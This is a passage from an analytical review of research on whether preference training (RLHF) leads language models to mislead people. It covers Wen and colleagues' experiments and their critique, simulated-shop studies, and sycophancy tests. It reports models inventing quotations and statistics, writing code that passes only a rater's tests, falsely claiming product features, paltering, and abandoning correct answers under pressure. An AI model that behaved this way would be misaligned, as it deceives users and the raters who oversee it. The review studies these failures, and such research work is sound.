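Hosking and colleagues had only preliminary evidence that training on human ratings increases assertiveness more than quality. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers got the same quality scores, including Cohere's Command 52B. But the models differ in many ways besides RLHF, and Cohere had also used preference scores to fine-tune Command. The researchers suggested a follow-up with equivalent base models.

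The models in both studies are long out of date, so their error rates are little evidence of how current assistants perform. The effect of tone on raters is less likely to have changed, because it is a finding about people.

### The same model, before and after

Wen and colleagues compared each model's answers to the same questions before and after further training. The training reward was an automatic stand-in for human judgment, so the models never trained on the judgments of the people who later evaluated them. Those people's approval could rise only if what the models learned from the stand-in also worked on them.

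In the first task, the model answered questions about long passages, many of them stories, from a dataset called QuALITY. The passages average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Each question came with two options, the right answer and the wrong one that had attracted the most votes from human annotators, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The starting model was Llama-2-7B, which the researchers had fine-tuned on 531 answers and arguments from an earlier study of debate. They then trained it in two separate versions:

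- The *task-specific* reward model predicted people's verdicts on answers to QuALITY questions and the arguments for them.
- The *general* reward model predicted which of two answers visitors to Arena would prefer.

In the second task, a coding model with 7 billion parameters wrote Python programs for difficult algorithmic problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average. The researchers did not have enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests. They chose this rule after a pilot study in which evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward correlated at 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between evaluators. The experiment therefore simulated preference training without using human ratings in the reward.

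For the story questions, Wen and colleagues hired 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, who could see the full passage and had three minutes per question. For the programs, they hired 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups had passed a trial phase, in which the researchers dropped people who blindly agreed with the model, cheated or worked carelessly. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts. They stated how confident they were that an answer was right, and anything above 50% counted as approval, so "not sure" did not.

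The table shows that correctness barely changed after training in any of the three cases, and on the story questions it stayed at about half.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Share of wrong verdicts by evaluators | Share of wrong answers that evaluators approved (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
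| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The values of f come from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, about 100 in each case, so each has a margin of error of several points. The increases are larger than that. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setting, made more mistakes on the trained model's answers, so the increases don't come from a few gullible people. The evaluators also tried at least as hard on those answers. On the story questions they used their full three minutes for both models, and on the programs they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

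The approval and error rates also show where the extra approvals went. In the earlier notation, the approval rate is ac + f(1 − c), and the share of wrong verdicts is f(1 − c) + (1 − a)c. Adding the two gives

approval rate + share of wrong verdicts = c + 2f(1 − c).

If c stays the same, f(1 − c), the share of all answers that are both wrong and approved, rises by half of the combined rise in the two rates. In programming, the rates rose by 14.3 and 14.4 points, so this share rose by about 14 points, which accounts for the whole increase in approval. On the story questions with the general reward, it accounts for 8.4 points of the 9.4-point increase in approval. With the task-specific reward, it rose by 10.8 points while approval rose by only 6.0, so evaluators must have approved fewer right answers than before.

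### How much was there before training

Before any training on a reward, f was already high. Evaluators approved 41.0% and 46.7% of the wrong answers about the stories and 29.6% of the wrong programs. Each figure is between 60% and 70% of its value after training. Something other than preference training can therefore account for most of the approvals that wrong answers received in this experiment. The capability reading's explanation, that raters miss errors, fits these approvals well.

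On the story questions, the starting values are not far below the 50% of wrong answers that evaluators would approve if they guessed between two options. Evaluators had only three minutes for a 5,000-token passage, so they probably had to guess on some questions.

After training, f was 65.1% with one reward and 70.2% with the other, well above the guessing rate. Trusting the model by default would also push f above 50%, but it cannot fully explain the result for the task-specific reward. If about half the answers are right, evaluators who approve everything or guess are wrong about half the time. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, so they must have approved wrong answers more often than right ones. This might be because the wrong option in each question was the one that had tempted the most annotators. If the trained model argued equally well for either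 option, evaluators may have tended to accept the more tempting one.

### How the wrong answers changed

Wen and colleagues also read the answers and the evaluators' comments. Both versions of the model invented evidence for the option they had chosen, so the fabrication did not start with preference training. Before training, the invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. On a question about the effects of making academic journals free to read, the trained model defended the wrong option with made-up quotations citing studies, percentages and dollar amounts, and the evaluator agreed because of the statistics. The trained model also contradicted itself less. In one case, the earlier version began by defending option A and ended by defending B, which revealed the error.

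Wrong programs written after training could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while those written before training typically failed the first one. The later programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators found them harder to read and relied more on tests. In one pair of wrong programs, the one written before training passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, and an evaluator could easily find its mistake in a clearly named function. The one written after training passed only 26.8% of the full set but passed every test the evaluator wrote.

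Some of these changes are improvements in a narrow sense. The trained coding model made fewer of the careless errors that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list, and a program without them is better even if it is still wrong. Part of the increase in f on programs may therefore come from subtle mistakes replacing obvious ones. Comparing only questions that the model gets wrong both before and after training doesn't completely remove this effect, because a program can go from badly wrong to slightly wrong. But this effect can't explain the pair just described, where the more convincing program was also the worse one.

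Wen and colleagues ran a control similar to the one suggested earlier for the side effects of training. They trained the models with the same method but rewarded only correct answers, or programs that passed all the tests. Evaluators then judged the output for 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and f rose much less than it had with the ordinary rewards.

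The comparison is clean for programming because the two rewards differ only in how many tests a program must pass. A reward based on two easy tests produced programs that fooled people, and a reward based on all the tests did so much less. The comparison is harder to interpret for the story questions because the control rewarded the chosen option and ignored the argument, so the model had no incentive to argue well. Evaluators found the arguments unconvincing and tended to choose "not sure", which counts as not approving. The control shows that reinforcement learning by itself does not make wrong answers more convincing. It does not show what happens when a reward favours both good arguments and correct answers.

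### What the models could see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reran Wen and colleagues' original code for the story questions with the general reward model. The reward again rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The fine-tuned starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B 88.5% of the time.

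Chandna and colleagues traced this to missing information. During training, the code cut each passage off at 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Llama 2's 4,096-token limit made some shortening unavoidable, but not nearly this much. The researchers had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and for 86–88% of the questions it judged the context insufficient to determine the right answer.

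The reward model received the question, the two options, and the chosen answer with its argument, but not the passage. A list of training inputs in the original paper's appendix is consistent with this, but the paper does not discuss the omission. Without the passage, a reward model cannot check whether a quotation is real or whether the argument matches the plot, so it can only score how plausible the argument sounds.

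This changes how to interpret the finding that correctness did not improve. On questions with two options, a model that always answers B is right about half the time no matter what it knows. The starting model was right about 52% of the time, which is close to chance, and it had little opportunity to learn to do better. The experiment's design largely explains why correctness stayed flat, so the result is weak evidence about what preference training does to a model that can read the whole story.

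The result fits the reweighting formula from the theory section. If the reward depends only on how convincing the argument sounds, training makes convincing arguments more common for both right and wrong options but doesn't change how often the model is right. If the reward also depends on whether the option is right, right answers become more common too.

This makes the control run a little puzzling, because correctness on the story questions rose when the reward depended on it directly. If that run used the same shortened passages, the model must have learned from something, perhaps the passages that still contained the answer or the wording of the options.

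Chandna and colleagues found similar but milder problems in the programming task. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. They suggest this limit may have encouraged denser code, which is harder to read. They did not rerun this experiment with corrections. Shortened descriptions are a good explanation for some of the wrong programs, but they do not obviously explain why the wrong programs passed the evaluators' own tests. The reward does explain this, because the model was trained with a reward for passing easy tests.

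### The corrected run

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the story experiment with the general reward model, this time showing the full passage to both the reward model and the model in training. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, which can take in much longer texts, and had the model reason step by step before choosing an option. In the original experiment, the model named its answer before arguing for it, so writing the argument could not change its choice.

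Reward and accuracy now rose together. Accuracy rose from 49% before training to 72% after, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%.

To see which change mattered, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and the new prompts but brought back the shortened passages and the reward model that could not see the passage. Accuracy dropped to little better than chance, so access to the full story explains most of the improvement in accuracy. But the original pattern, in which reward goes up while accuracy goes down, did not return. This result does not support the claim in their summary that the missing information was entirely responsible for the pattern. The newer model or the new prompts must have helped remove it, but the researchers did not test these separately. They argue that the original result looks fragile in either case, because a different model or a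 modest change of prompt was enough to make it disappear.

The pattern they looked for also differs slightly from the one that matters here. In the original experiment, accuracy fell by only about two points, and the important finding was that people approved more of the wrong answers. A model could raise f by arguing more persuasively while its accuracy stayed at chance. Only human evaluators could detect that, and the corrected experiment had none, so it does not show whether the remaining wrong answers, 28% of the total, were easier or harder to catch than before.

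Besides restoring missing text, the corrections added instructions for the reward model to give wrong answers a low score. They also described a system that marks each quotation as verified if it appears word for word in the story, and unverified if it doesn't. Fabricated quotations, which had fooled evaluators in the original experiment, would be marked unverified. These changes made the new reward much more accurate at assessing correctness than a person with three minutes and no such tool.

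The researchers acknowledge that they corrected only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. Each run took eight high-end processors about three days, which kept them from testing more variations. They do not dispute that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but they argue that this experiment provides little evidence about how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF.

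### The reply

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team said that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, not bugs, because human evaluators realistically have limited information too. In a written reply, the team argued that a person with limited time cannot check a long article either, so a reward model without the article fairly imitates such a person. They pointed out that they had not prompted or fine-tuned the model to deceive anyone, and that the reward did not explicitly favour deception. They added that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that many companies cannot afford to do otherwise.

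The argument about limited time has some merit for the reward model. Raters often judge answers without reading everything the answers are based on, and Lang and colleagues' theory covers this situation. But three minutes with a passage still gives raters more information than having no passage. The original team also cited earlier work in which the judges could not read the passage, and Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had other sources of information.

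The argument is a weaker justification for shortening the passage the model sees in training. A rater's lack of time is no reason to hide most of the story from the model. Few developers would deliberately train an assistant on questions it usually has no way of answering, although a company with little computing power might end up doing so.

The reply also described the experiment as a model organism, a system that researchers build to exhibit a failure so that they can study it. The paper had instead presented it as a study of misleading behaviour under "a standard RLHF pipeline", and had contrasted it with studies that cause the behaviour on purpose. The team still maintains that the deception of human evaluators was unintended, but concedes that intention is a matter of degree and that people can disagree about where to draw the line.

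### Why the answers were wrong, and why people believed them

The dispute is mostly about why the answers were wrong. On the story questions, missing information is a good explanation. The model usually lacked the information needed to identify the right option, and it did little better than a coin flip both before and after preference training. This closely fits the capability reading, except that the experimenters had withheld the information, so a better model would not have helped. Giving the model the whole story raised accuracy by 23 points.

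People believed the model's wrong answers more often after training. The main change was that the model's invented support for its guesses, which had been clumsy, became convincing to them. Missing information does not explain the increase, because the model was wrong about the same questions both times, and the evaluators had the full passage and the same three minutes. The control run, which used the same training method with a different reward, showed this effect much less. For this model and these rewards, the weak form of the approval reading best explains the increase in f.

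How far the result generalizes depends on how well the reward can detect errors. In the original experiment, the reward model could not check the argument against the story, and training improved the arguments but not the answers. Training produced many more right answers in the corrected experiment, where the reward model had the full story and instructions to mark down wrong answers. Reward models for commercial assistants probably fall in between, closer to the corrected experiment on short factual questions and closer to the original on long documents that no rater has time to read. The increases of 18 to 24 points in f are therefore poor estimates for an ordinary assistant, and Chandna and colleagues may well be right that they are much too high.

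The programming result is less open to this criticism because the original paper disclosed its weak reward and the control differs in only one respect. The result shows what happens when a developer rewards programs for passing the kind of test a hurried person would write, but it does not show that real ratings of code have the same effect, because the training used no human ratings.

None of these experiments supports the strong form. A model that has seen a tenth of a story usually has no right answer to abandon. The trained coding model might have been able to write correct programs that it no longer wrote, but its correctness did not fall, and nobody tested whether other prompts would produce better programs. There is also no evidence that it registered which of its programs were wrong, since a probe of its internal activations identified them little better than chance. Testing the strong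 form requires a model that demonstrably has the answer, for instance because the researchers have put the relevant facts in its prompt.

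## Experiments that control what the model knows

Researchers can make sure a model has the answer by putting it in the prompt. They can also leave it out, or state that the information is missing. If the model gives a false answer when the prompt contains the true one, missing knowledge is not the reason. The model could still have misread the prompt, so the experiment needs a baseline for how often this happens.

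### A simulated shop

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated online shop. A customer wants a product, such as a television, with one essential feature, such as 8K resolution. The shop offers three options. The assistant's prompt lists the features of each, but the customer sees only the prices and has to ask the assistant about the features.

In each of 1,200 scenarios, the researchers wrote three versions of the cheapest option's entry in the hidden list, with the required feature marked as present, absent, or "not specified". They chose the cheapest option because customers would be happiest to hear that it meets their requirement, which gives the assistant a particularly strong incentive to say yes falsely. Another language model then classified what the assistant claimed about the feature.

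The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, before and after preference training on the satisfaction of simulated customers.

| Hidden list | Assistant claims the feature is present | Assistant is uncertain | Assistant claims it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |
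| Not specified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |

Averaged over the three versions, the share of correct claims fell from 71% to 44%. An older model, Llama-2-7B, changed similarly, with false claims rising from 18.8% to 70.9% when the list marked the feature as absent.

The row for absent features matters most. Before training, Llama-3-8B wrongly claimed the feature in 11.8% of these cases, a rough estimate of how often it misread the list. After training it did so in 67.9%, so in at least 56% of these cases it made a false claim that it had not made before. Nearly all the change was toward claiming the feature, whereas if training had damaged the model's ability to read the list, it should have made errors in both directions.

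Under the reweighting formula from the theory section, training multiplied the odds of a positive claim by about 16 when the feature was absent and by about 21 when the list did not specify it. Both factors are well above the mild 2 to 1 pressure considered in that section.

Liang and colleagues also measured how strongly the assistant's claims depended on the facts, using Cramér's V, which is 0 if the assistant makes each kind of claim equally often whatever the list contains, and 1 if each fact always goes with its own claim. It fell from 0.575 before training to 0.269 after. The facts still had some influence, since the assistant claimed the feature 30 percentage points less often when it was absent than when it was present.

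### Comparing belief with claim

The model's claims could have become less accurate because its beliefs did, or because it stopped reporting what it believed. To find out which, Liang and colleagues asked the model directly whether the option had the feature, yes or no, and took the probability it gave to "yes" as its belief. This is a simple version of measured belief as defined earlier, since it uses the first token of one answer rather than consistency across many answers.

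Their *Bullshit Index* compares these beliefs with the claims the assistant makes to customers:

index = 1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between belief (a number from 0 to 1) and claim (1 for yes, 0 for no). It can be written as

r = (average belief behind yes claims − average belief behind no claims) × √(q(1 − q)) / s,

where q is the share of claims that are yes and s is the standard deviation of the beliefs.

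Take an invented example with four products, for which the model's beliefs are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. Their standard deviation is 0.35.

| Claims about the four products | r | Index |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, no, no | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| no, no, yes, yes | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| yes, no, no, yes | 0 | 1 |
| yes, yes, yes, no | 0.65 | 0.35 |

An honest model and a consistent liar both have an index near zero, because their claims depend on their beliefs. The sign of r distinguishes them. The index reaches 1 when claims have no linear relation to belief.

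The last row shows a weakness of the index. This model answers no only for the product it rates least likely to have the feature, so its claims still follow its beliefs, but it needs much less confidence to answer yes. A rise in the index can therefore mean that the model's claims depend less on its beliefs, or only that it answers yes at lower confidence. If it answers yes for every product, the correlation and the index are both undefined.

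After preference training, the index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Positive claims increased most where the model gave "yes" a low probability. Liang and colleagues conclude that training mainly made the model uncommitted to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it. The evidence supports this, but part of the rise probably came from a lower threshold for making positive claims, since most claims were positive after training.

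The belief measure is also crude. When the list reads "not specified", neither "yes" nor "no" is a good answer, but the belief question allows only those two. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty. The paper does not report a more direct figure, the share of false claims about absent features for which the same model answers "no" to the belief question.

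The paper also reports indices of 0.95 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.99 for GPT-4o on a different set of scenarios, but these are hard to interpret. The researchers used only scenarios whose prompt mentioned a drawback, and the belief question asked whether that drawback was real, so the right answer was always yes. If a model's belief hardly varies, it cannot correlate strongly with anything, and the index will be close to 1 even if the model usually discloses the drawback. The correlations printed next to these indices also do not fit the formula, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.

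### Between ignorance and lying

The index takes its name from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*. Frankfurt's bullshitter wants to make an impression and doesn't care whether the words are true. He differs from a liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, and from an honest but ignorant person, who says what they believe and gets it wrong.

Ignorance does not explain the false claims about absent features, but those claims do not show that the assistant was lying either. A salesman who tells every customer that a product is suitable may be lying when it isn't, or he may be saying yes without checking. The facts still affected what Liang and colleagues' assistant claimed, so it was not completely indifferent to them, but it could have learned a general habit of saying yes that the facts only partly limited.

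The strong form of the approval reading does not depend on which of these is right. An assistant that says yes out of habit can fit that form without recalling the fact and deciding to contradict it.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that RLHF makes models indifferent to truth by design, because it rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone but not truth. This is nearly right for the shop experiment, where the simulated customer could not see the feature list. It is too strong as a general claim, because raters do catch some errors.

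How much a model reasons before it answers might help distinguish a habit from a deliberate override. *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026) instructed three models to tell the truth, lie or bullshit. The models generally reasoned least when telling the truth, but they differed in how they carried out the instruction to bullshit. However, they were told to answer untruthfully, and a habit learned in training might not need the extra reasoning.

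An assistant can also mislead without making a false claim, which Liang and colleagues call *paltering*. In one example, a customer needs a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Option C, at $302, is listed as having one, while the filter type for Option B, at $268, is not specified. After training, the assistant recommended Option B as the cheapest option that "may meet your requirement" and did not mention that Option C definitely had the filter. In a regression on customers' outcomes, paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 before training and 0.89 after it, on a scale where the best purchase scores 1 and an unsuitable one scores −1. A language model identified the paltering. When people tried to identify it in a separate set of replies, they agreed with each other only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

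The index can miss paltering because it covers only explicit claims. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) measures how far the listener's beliefs are from the facts. In one of its examples, a home buyer's distance from the truth is 2, 2, 1 and then 0 over a conversation. The average change is −0.67, so the conversation informed the buyer. A seller who palters well would make the average change positive without stating anything false.

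### Changing only the feedback

The trained models in the shop experiment came from a companion study by the same group, so the two papers are not independent evidence. That study, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), compared these models with others trained on feedback from customers who already knew how their purchase had turned out.

A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It talked to the assistants of two shops, decided what to buy, and chose the shop whose service it found more satisfactory. In the *immediate* version, it made this choice before learning whether the product met its requirement. In the *hindsight* version, it first learned this from a simulation. About 10,000 such comparisons were used as training data.

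The researchers scored the customer's outcome using a measure they call true utility. It is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product does not meet the requirement. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

In one test conversation, Options A and C were 8K televisions costing $1,860 and $1,438. Option B cost $1,010, and its resolution was not listed. The assistant trained on immediate feedback correctly told the customer that A and C were 8K, then recommended B as the most affordable choice and claimed that B was 8K too. The assistant trained with hindsight recommended C. Buying C scores 1, while buying A scores 1,438/1,860, or 0.77.

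The study also tested the assistants on 200 people recruited online, each of whom went through one of ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated customers, Llama-2-7B: satisfaction (−1 to 1) | 0.97 | 0.41 |
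| Simulated customers, Llama-2-7B: true utility | −0.71 | 0.18 |
| People, Llama-3-8B: first rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People, Llama-3-8B: second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| People, Llama-3-8B: true utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| People, Llama-3-8B: regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A true utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that did not meet their requirement, yet their satisfaction was near the top of the scale. People's first ratings were nearly the same for both assistants, so no one could have told from those ratings which one was misleading its customers.

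Changing only the feedback is a strong test because the two versions start from the same model, have the same kind of product lists in their prompts and go through the same training method. Ignorance, model size and the general side effects of training are much the same in both, so they cannot explain the difference in results. In their control, Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers directly. Here, both versions were rewarded for a customer's satisfaction and differed only in what the customer knew when giving feedback.

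The false claims thus came from the raters' ignorance rather than the assistant's. The capability reading is correct that the raters missed the errors, as in Lang and colleagues' theory of raters who see too little. But training on those raters' judgments led the assistant to make false claims that its own prompt contradicted, as the strong form describes.

The hindsight did not have to be very accurate. When the small assistant model simulated the outcomes itself, true utility still reached 0.12. The simulation did not depend on what the assistant had told the customer, so the assistant could not get better feedback by raising false hopes.

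The evidence that simulated customers behave like people is weaker. Liang and colleagues compared simulated customers with people in ten scenarios, with 30 people judging each, and the simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority every time. Ten matches out of ten are compatible with a true agreement rate of about 75%. The study with 200 people is better evidence because it shows that the trained assistant also misled real customers, even though none of their ratings were used in training.

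### How much depends on the shop

The shop setup rewarded false claims unusually well. The customer had one requirement, the assistant could tell from the question which answer would please, and the rater could not check anything. The researchers also focused on the option where the incentive to give a false yes was strongest. Before this training, the assistants already replied like finished products, so the starting models had probably been through Meta's own preference training. If so, Llama-3-8B still gave the right answer about absent features 62% of the time after ordinary preference training, and this fell to 26% only after thousands of extra comparisons from customers who could not check the answers.

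However, raters normally judge an answer before its consequences are known, and *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out that current RLHF still relies on such judgments. Commercial developers use a much wider range of prompts, though, and some of their raters can look things up.

A similar experiment, in which less depended on any single claim, found a much smaller effect. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, gave two models of about 8 billion parameters real product descriptions and trained them on sales pitches that simulated customers preferred. Misrepresentation of the product rose from 0.91% to at most 1.43% of pitches for one model, and from 2.28% to at most 2.60% for the other. These customers had no absolute requirements that a product might fail to meet, so a truthful pitch could sell well. The training method was also milder, mainly having the model imitate its own winning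 pitches. The large effect in the shop experiment therefore shows what training on approval can do when lying is well rewarded, rather than its usual effect.

### Larger models

Nobody appears to have repeated the shop experiment on a much larger model. Related work from 2026 suggests that size alone would not settle the matter.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, rewarding them for satisfying simulated users. Some of these users wanted encouragement for a harmful choice or agreement with their politics. Larger models took less advantage of such users when playing a life coach (the rank correlation with size was −0.84), but more when playing a general assistant giving advice (+0.81) and in political conversations (+0.72). The experiment concerns harmful encouragement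 and political flattery, not facts that the researchers put in the prompt, but it gives no reason to expect the problem to shrink steadily with size.

In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) controlled the information in the prompt and tested models with up to 70 billion parameters as well as commercial ones. They asked each model to summarise documents that came in two versions, one with a claim the model accepts and one with a claim it rejects. They then measured how much less often the model faithfully reported the rejected claim than the accepted one. For Tülu-3 70B, an open model with published intermediate versions, the difference was 4.2 percentage points after instruction tuning. It grew to 31.2 points after direct preference optimization, a form of preference training that needs no separate reward model. On safety-related documents with rejected claims,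 the share of summaries that silently reversed the claim rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

A large model can misreport a text in its prompt, and preference training can make this much more common. But the misreports in this study shifted toward what the models otherwise treat as true or acceptable, not toward what a user hoped to hear. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that faithful summaries of objectionable claims were rated worse in the preference data. If that is right, the cause is still training on judgments of answers, but the result is closer to unwanted correction than to flattery.

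### When the answer is not in the prompt

Most questions to an assistant do not include the answer. The model has to retrieve it from what it learned in pretraining and may fail, so a false answer could be due to ignorance.

The pleasing answer is also harder to identify than in the shop, where it was always yes. Nothing in a question like "When did this bridge open?" shows which year would please the user, so a model trained on approval has no particular wrong answer to move toward. It could learn to sound more certain, but that fits the weak form. The shop result should apply best to questions where the user's hopes are obvious and the model has good information, such as whether a symptom is harmless or a business plan is sound.

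The "not specified" condition is the closest to ordinary ignorance, and false claims were most frequent there. But the prompt told the assistant that the information was missing. In an ordinary conversation, a model has to recognize this on its own, which may make confident guesses more common for reasons unrelated to approval.

There is weak direct evidence of spillover. After training on immediate feedback in the shop alone, Llama-3-8B became worse at recognising made-up answers to general questions, with accuracy falling from 57% to 50%. The hindsight version scored 58%. Guessing would score about 50% on this yes-or-no test, so the model was barely better than chance to begin with. Liang and colleagues' four categories of misleading language, which include paltering and unverified claims, also became more common outside the shop. They rose by 8% to 10% across 2,400 scenarios with other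 kinds of assistants, compared with 27% to 58% in the shop. Some of the 2,400 scenarios still gave the assistant private information about a product's weaknesses, so they only partly test what happens when the model has to rely on its own knowledge.

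## Asking the same question under a different prompt

Liang and colleagues could be sure that their shop assistant had the facts, because they put them in its prompt. When the prompt does not contain the answer, researchers often check whether the model has it by asking the question again under a different prompt. If the new answer is right, it is tempting to conclude that the model knew the truth and gave a wrong answer to please. The argument has four steps:

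1. The model answers wrongly in the setting where people rate it.
2. It answers rightly under another prompt.
3. So it had the right answer available.
4. So it gave the wrong one because training rewarded approval.

### How the argument can fail

The simplest problem with this test is that a model can give the right answer by luck. Suppose a model knows nothing about a set of yes-or-no questions, so it repeats whatever the user suggests and guesses when the user suggests nothing. When users suggest the wrong answer, it is always wrong. Without a suggestion it is right half the time, so on half the questions it appears to have known the answer and abandoned it, when it had only guessed. Trying more prompts makes this worse. With ten attempts, a guesser gives the right answer at least once on 99.9% of yes-or-no questions and on 94% of questions with four options.

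The second prompt may also help the model find an answer it did not have before, for example by including a hint or an instruction to reason step by step.

A model's retrieval of facts can also be unstable. A model that correctly recalls that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk may still name the wrong band when asked who first played there, even though nobody would find that answer more pleasing.

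Even if the model did have the answer, the two prompts may differ in ways unrelated to approval. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured one such difference in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They put a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question and used the model's probabilities to calculate how much this raised the log-odds of B against the answer the model had preferred. They call this increase the *push*. A push of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

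The control sentence, "One of the listed options is B", doesn't indicate that B is correct. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, it still caused between half and all of the shift toward B caused by a professor's statement that the answer is B, and between a third and three quarters of the shift caused by a user who insisted on B. Much of what looks like deference is therefore a response to the letter appearing in the prompt.

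The share of changed answers can mislead because it also depends on how strongly the model preferred its original answers. A push of 2 in log-odds toward B changes the answer if the preferred answer leads B by 1, but not if it leads by 3. A model can therefore change fewer answers than another model even when users' remarks affect both equally.

Other explanations are harder to measure. The model may be following an instruction, playing a role described in the prompt, or reasonably treating the user's opinion as evidence.

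### What success and failure can show

A right answer under another prompt shows that the model had the ability to answer, provided that luck and hints are not responsible. If the answer is still wrong, researchers can't completely rule out that ability, because a better prompt, more samples or a little further training might still bring out the right answer.

Researchers can't keep testing indefinitely for what a model knows. If they rely on measured belief, they will treat a model that is consistently wrong under neutral prompts as having no right answer to abandon. This may wrongly count against the strong form of the approval-seeking explanation if raters taught the model a popular misconception.

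A good test needs at least four controls:

- *Repeated samples.* Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, estimate what a model knows by the share of right answers among several samples. Three right answers out of ten give an expected accuracy of 0.3, and one of their methods counts a question as known only if this figure reaches a chosen threshold. Repetition also shows how many changes to expect by chance. Suppose a model answers each question correctly 70% of the time under any prompt. If researchers select the questions that it got right once, it will get 30% of them wrong the next time, even if the new prompt has no effect.
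- *Paraphrases.* A difference that disappears when the researchers reword either prompt probably comes from retrieval. Yao and colleagues used two wordings of each suggestion.
- *Neutral prompts of equal length.* These contain an extra sentence that takes no side, such as the bare mention of B. For tests with a second message, Yao and colleagues included "Please give your final answer" alongside an objection to the first answer.
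- *Pressure in both directions.* The user should suggest the right answer on some occasions and the wrong one on others. If accuracy falls even when the user suggests the right answer, something other than agreement is at work.

These controls can show that the model was able to give the right answer and that the user's remark led it to give a different one, but not that ratings taught it to do so. To show that, researchers need to compare models before and after preference training, or find out what raters reward.

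### Suggested answers and "are you sure?"

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) introduced the tests that later studies have adapted, including the SycophancyEval prompts that Shapira and colleagues used. Earlier studies had put suggested answers in multiple-choice questions. Sharma and colleagues extended this to open-ended questions and tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

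In the suggested-answer test, the user tentatively suggests the right answer, suggests a wrong one, or doubts the right one, depending on the version. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by up to 27%. The drop was largest for Llama 2, and GPT-4 was the most robust.

In one example from the "are you sure?" test, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020, then apologised and changed its answer to India when the user objected. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Assistants sometimes gave up correct answers after saying they were highly confident in them.

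A third test checked the assistants' knowledge most directly. The researchers chose 15 famous poems that every assistant could attribute to the right poet, then asked for an analysis of each poem in a prompt that named the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the wrong name without correcting it. They knew the right name but may not have retrieved it while writing the analysis. The user had asked about the poem, not its author, so they may sometimes have failed to check the premise. Asking for the same analysis without naming any poet would help to separate such failures from approval-seeking.

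Sharma and colleagues separately tested whether people prefer answers that agree with them. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data in terms of 23 features, then fitted a model to predict from those features which answer people had preferred. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though no single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred.

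They also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, on 266 common misconceptions. It preferred a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception to a bare correction 95% of the time. That preference probably reflects writing quality as much as agreement, because the researchers had picked the best of 4,096 persuasive answers, while the corrections gave no explanation. When the correction also explained the mistake, the reward model usually preferred it, but still chose the false answer 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

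Crowd workers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, though less reliably on harder misconceptions. They did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up, so their mistakes seem to come from failing to spot errors rather than from liking flattery.

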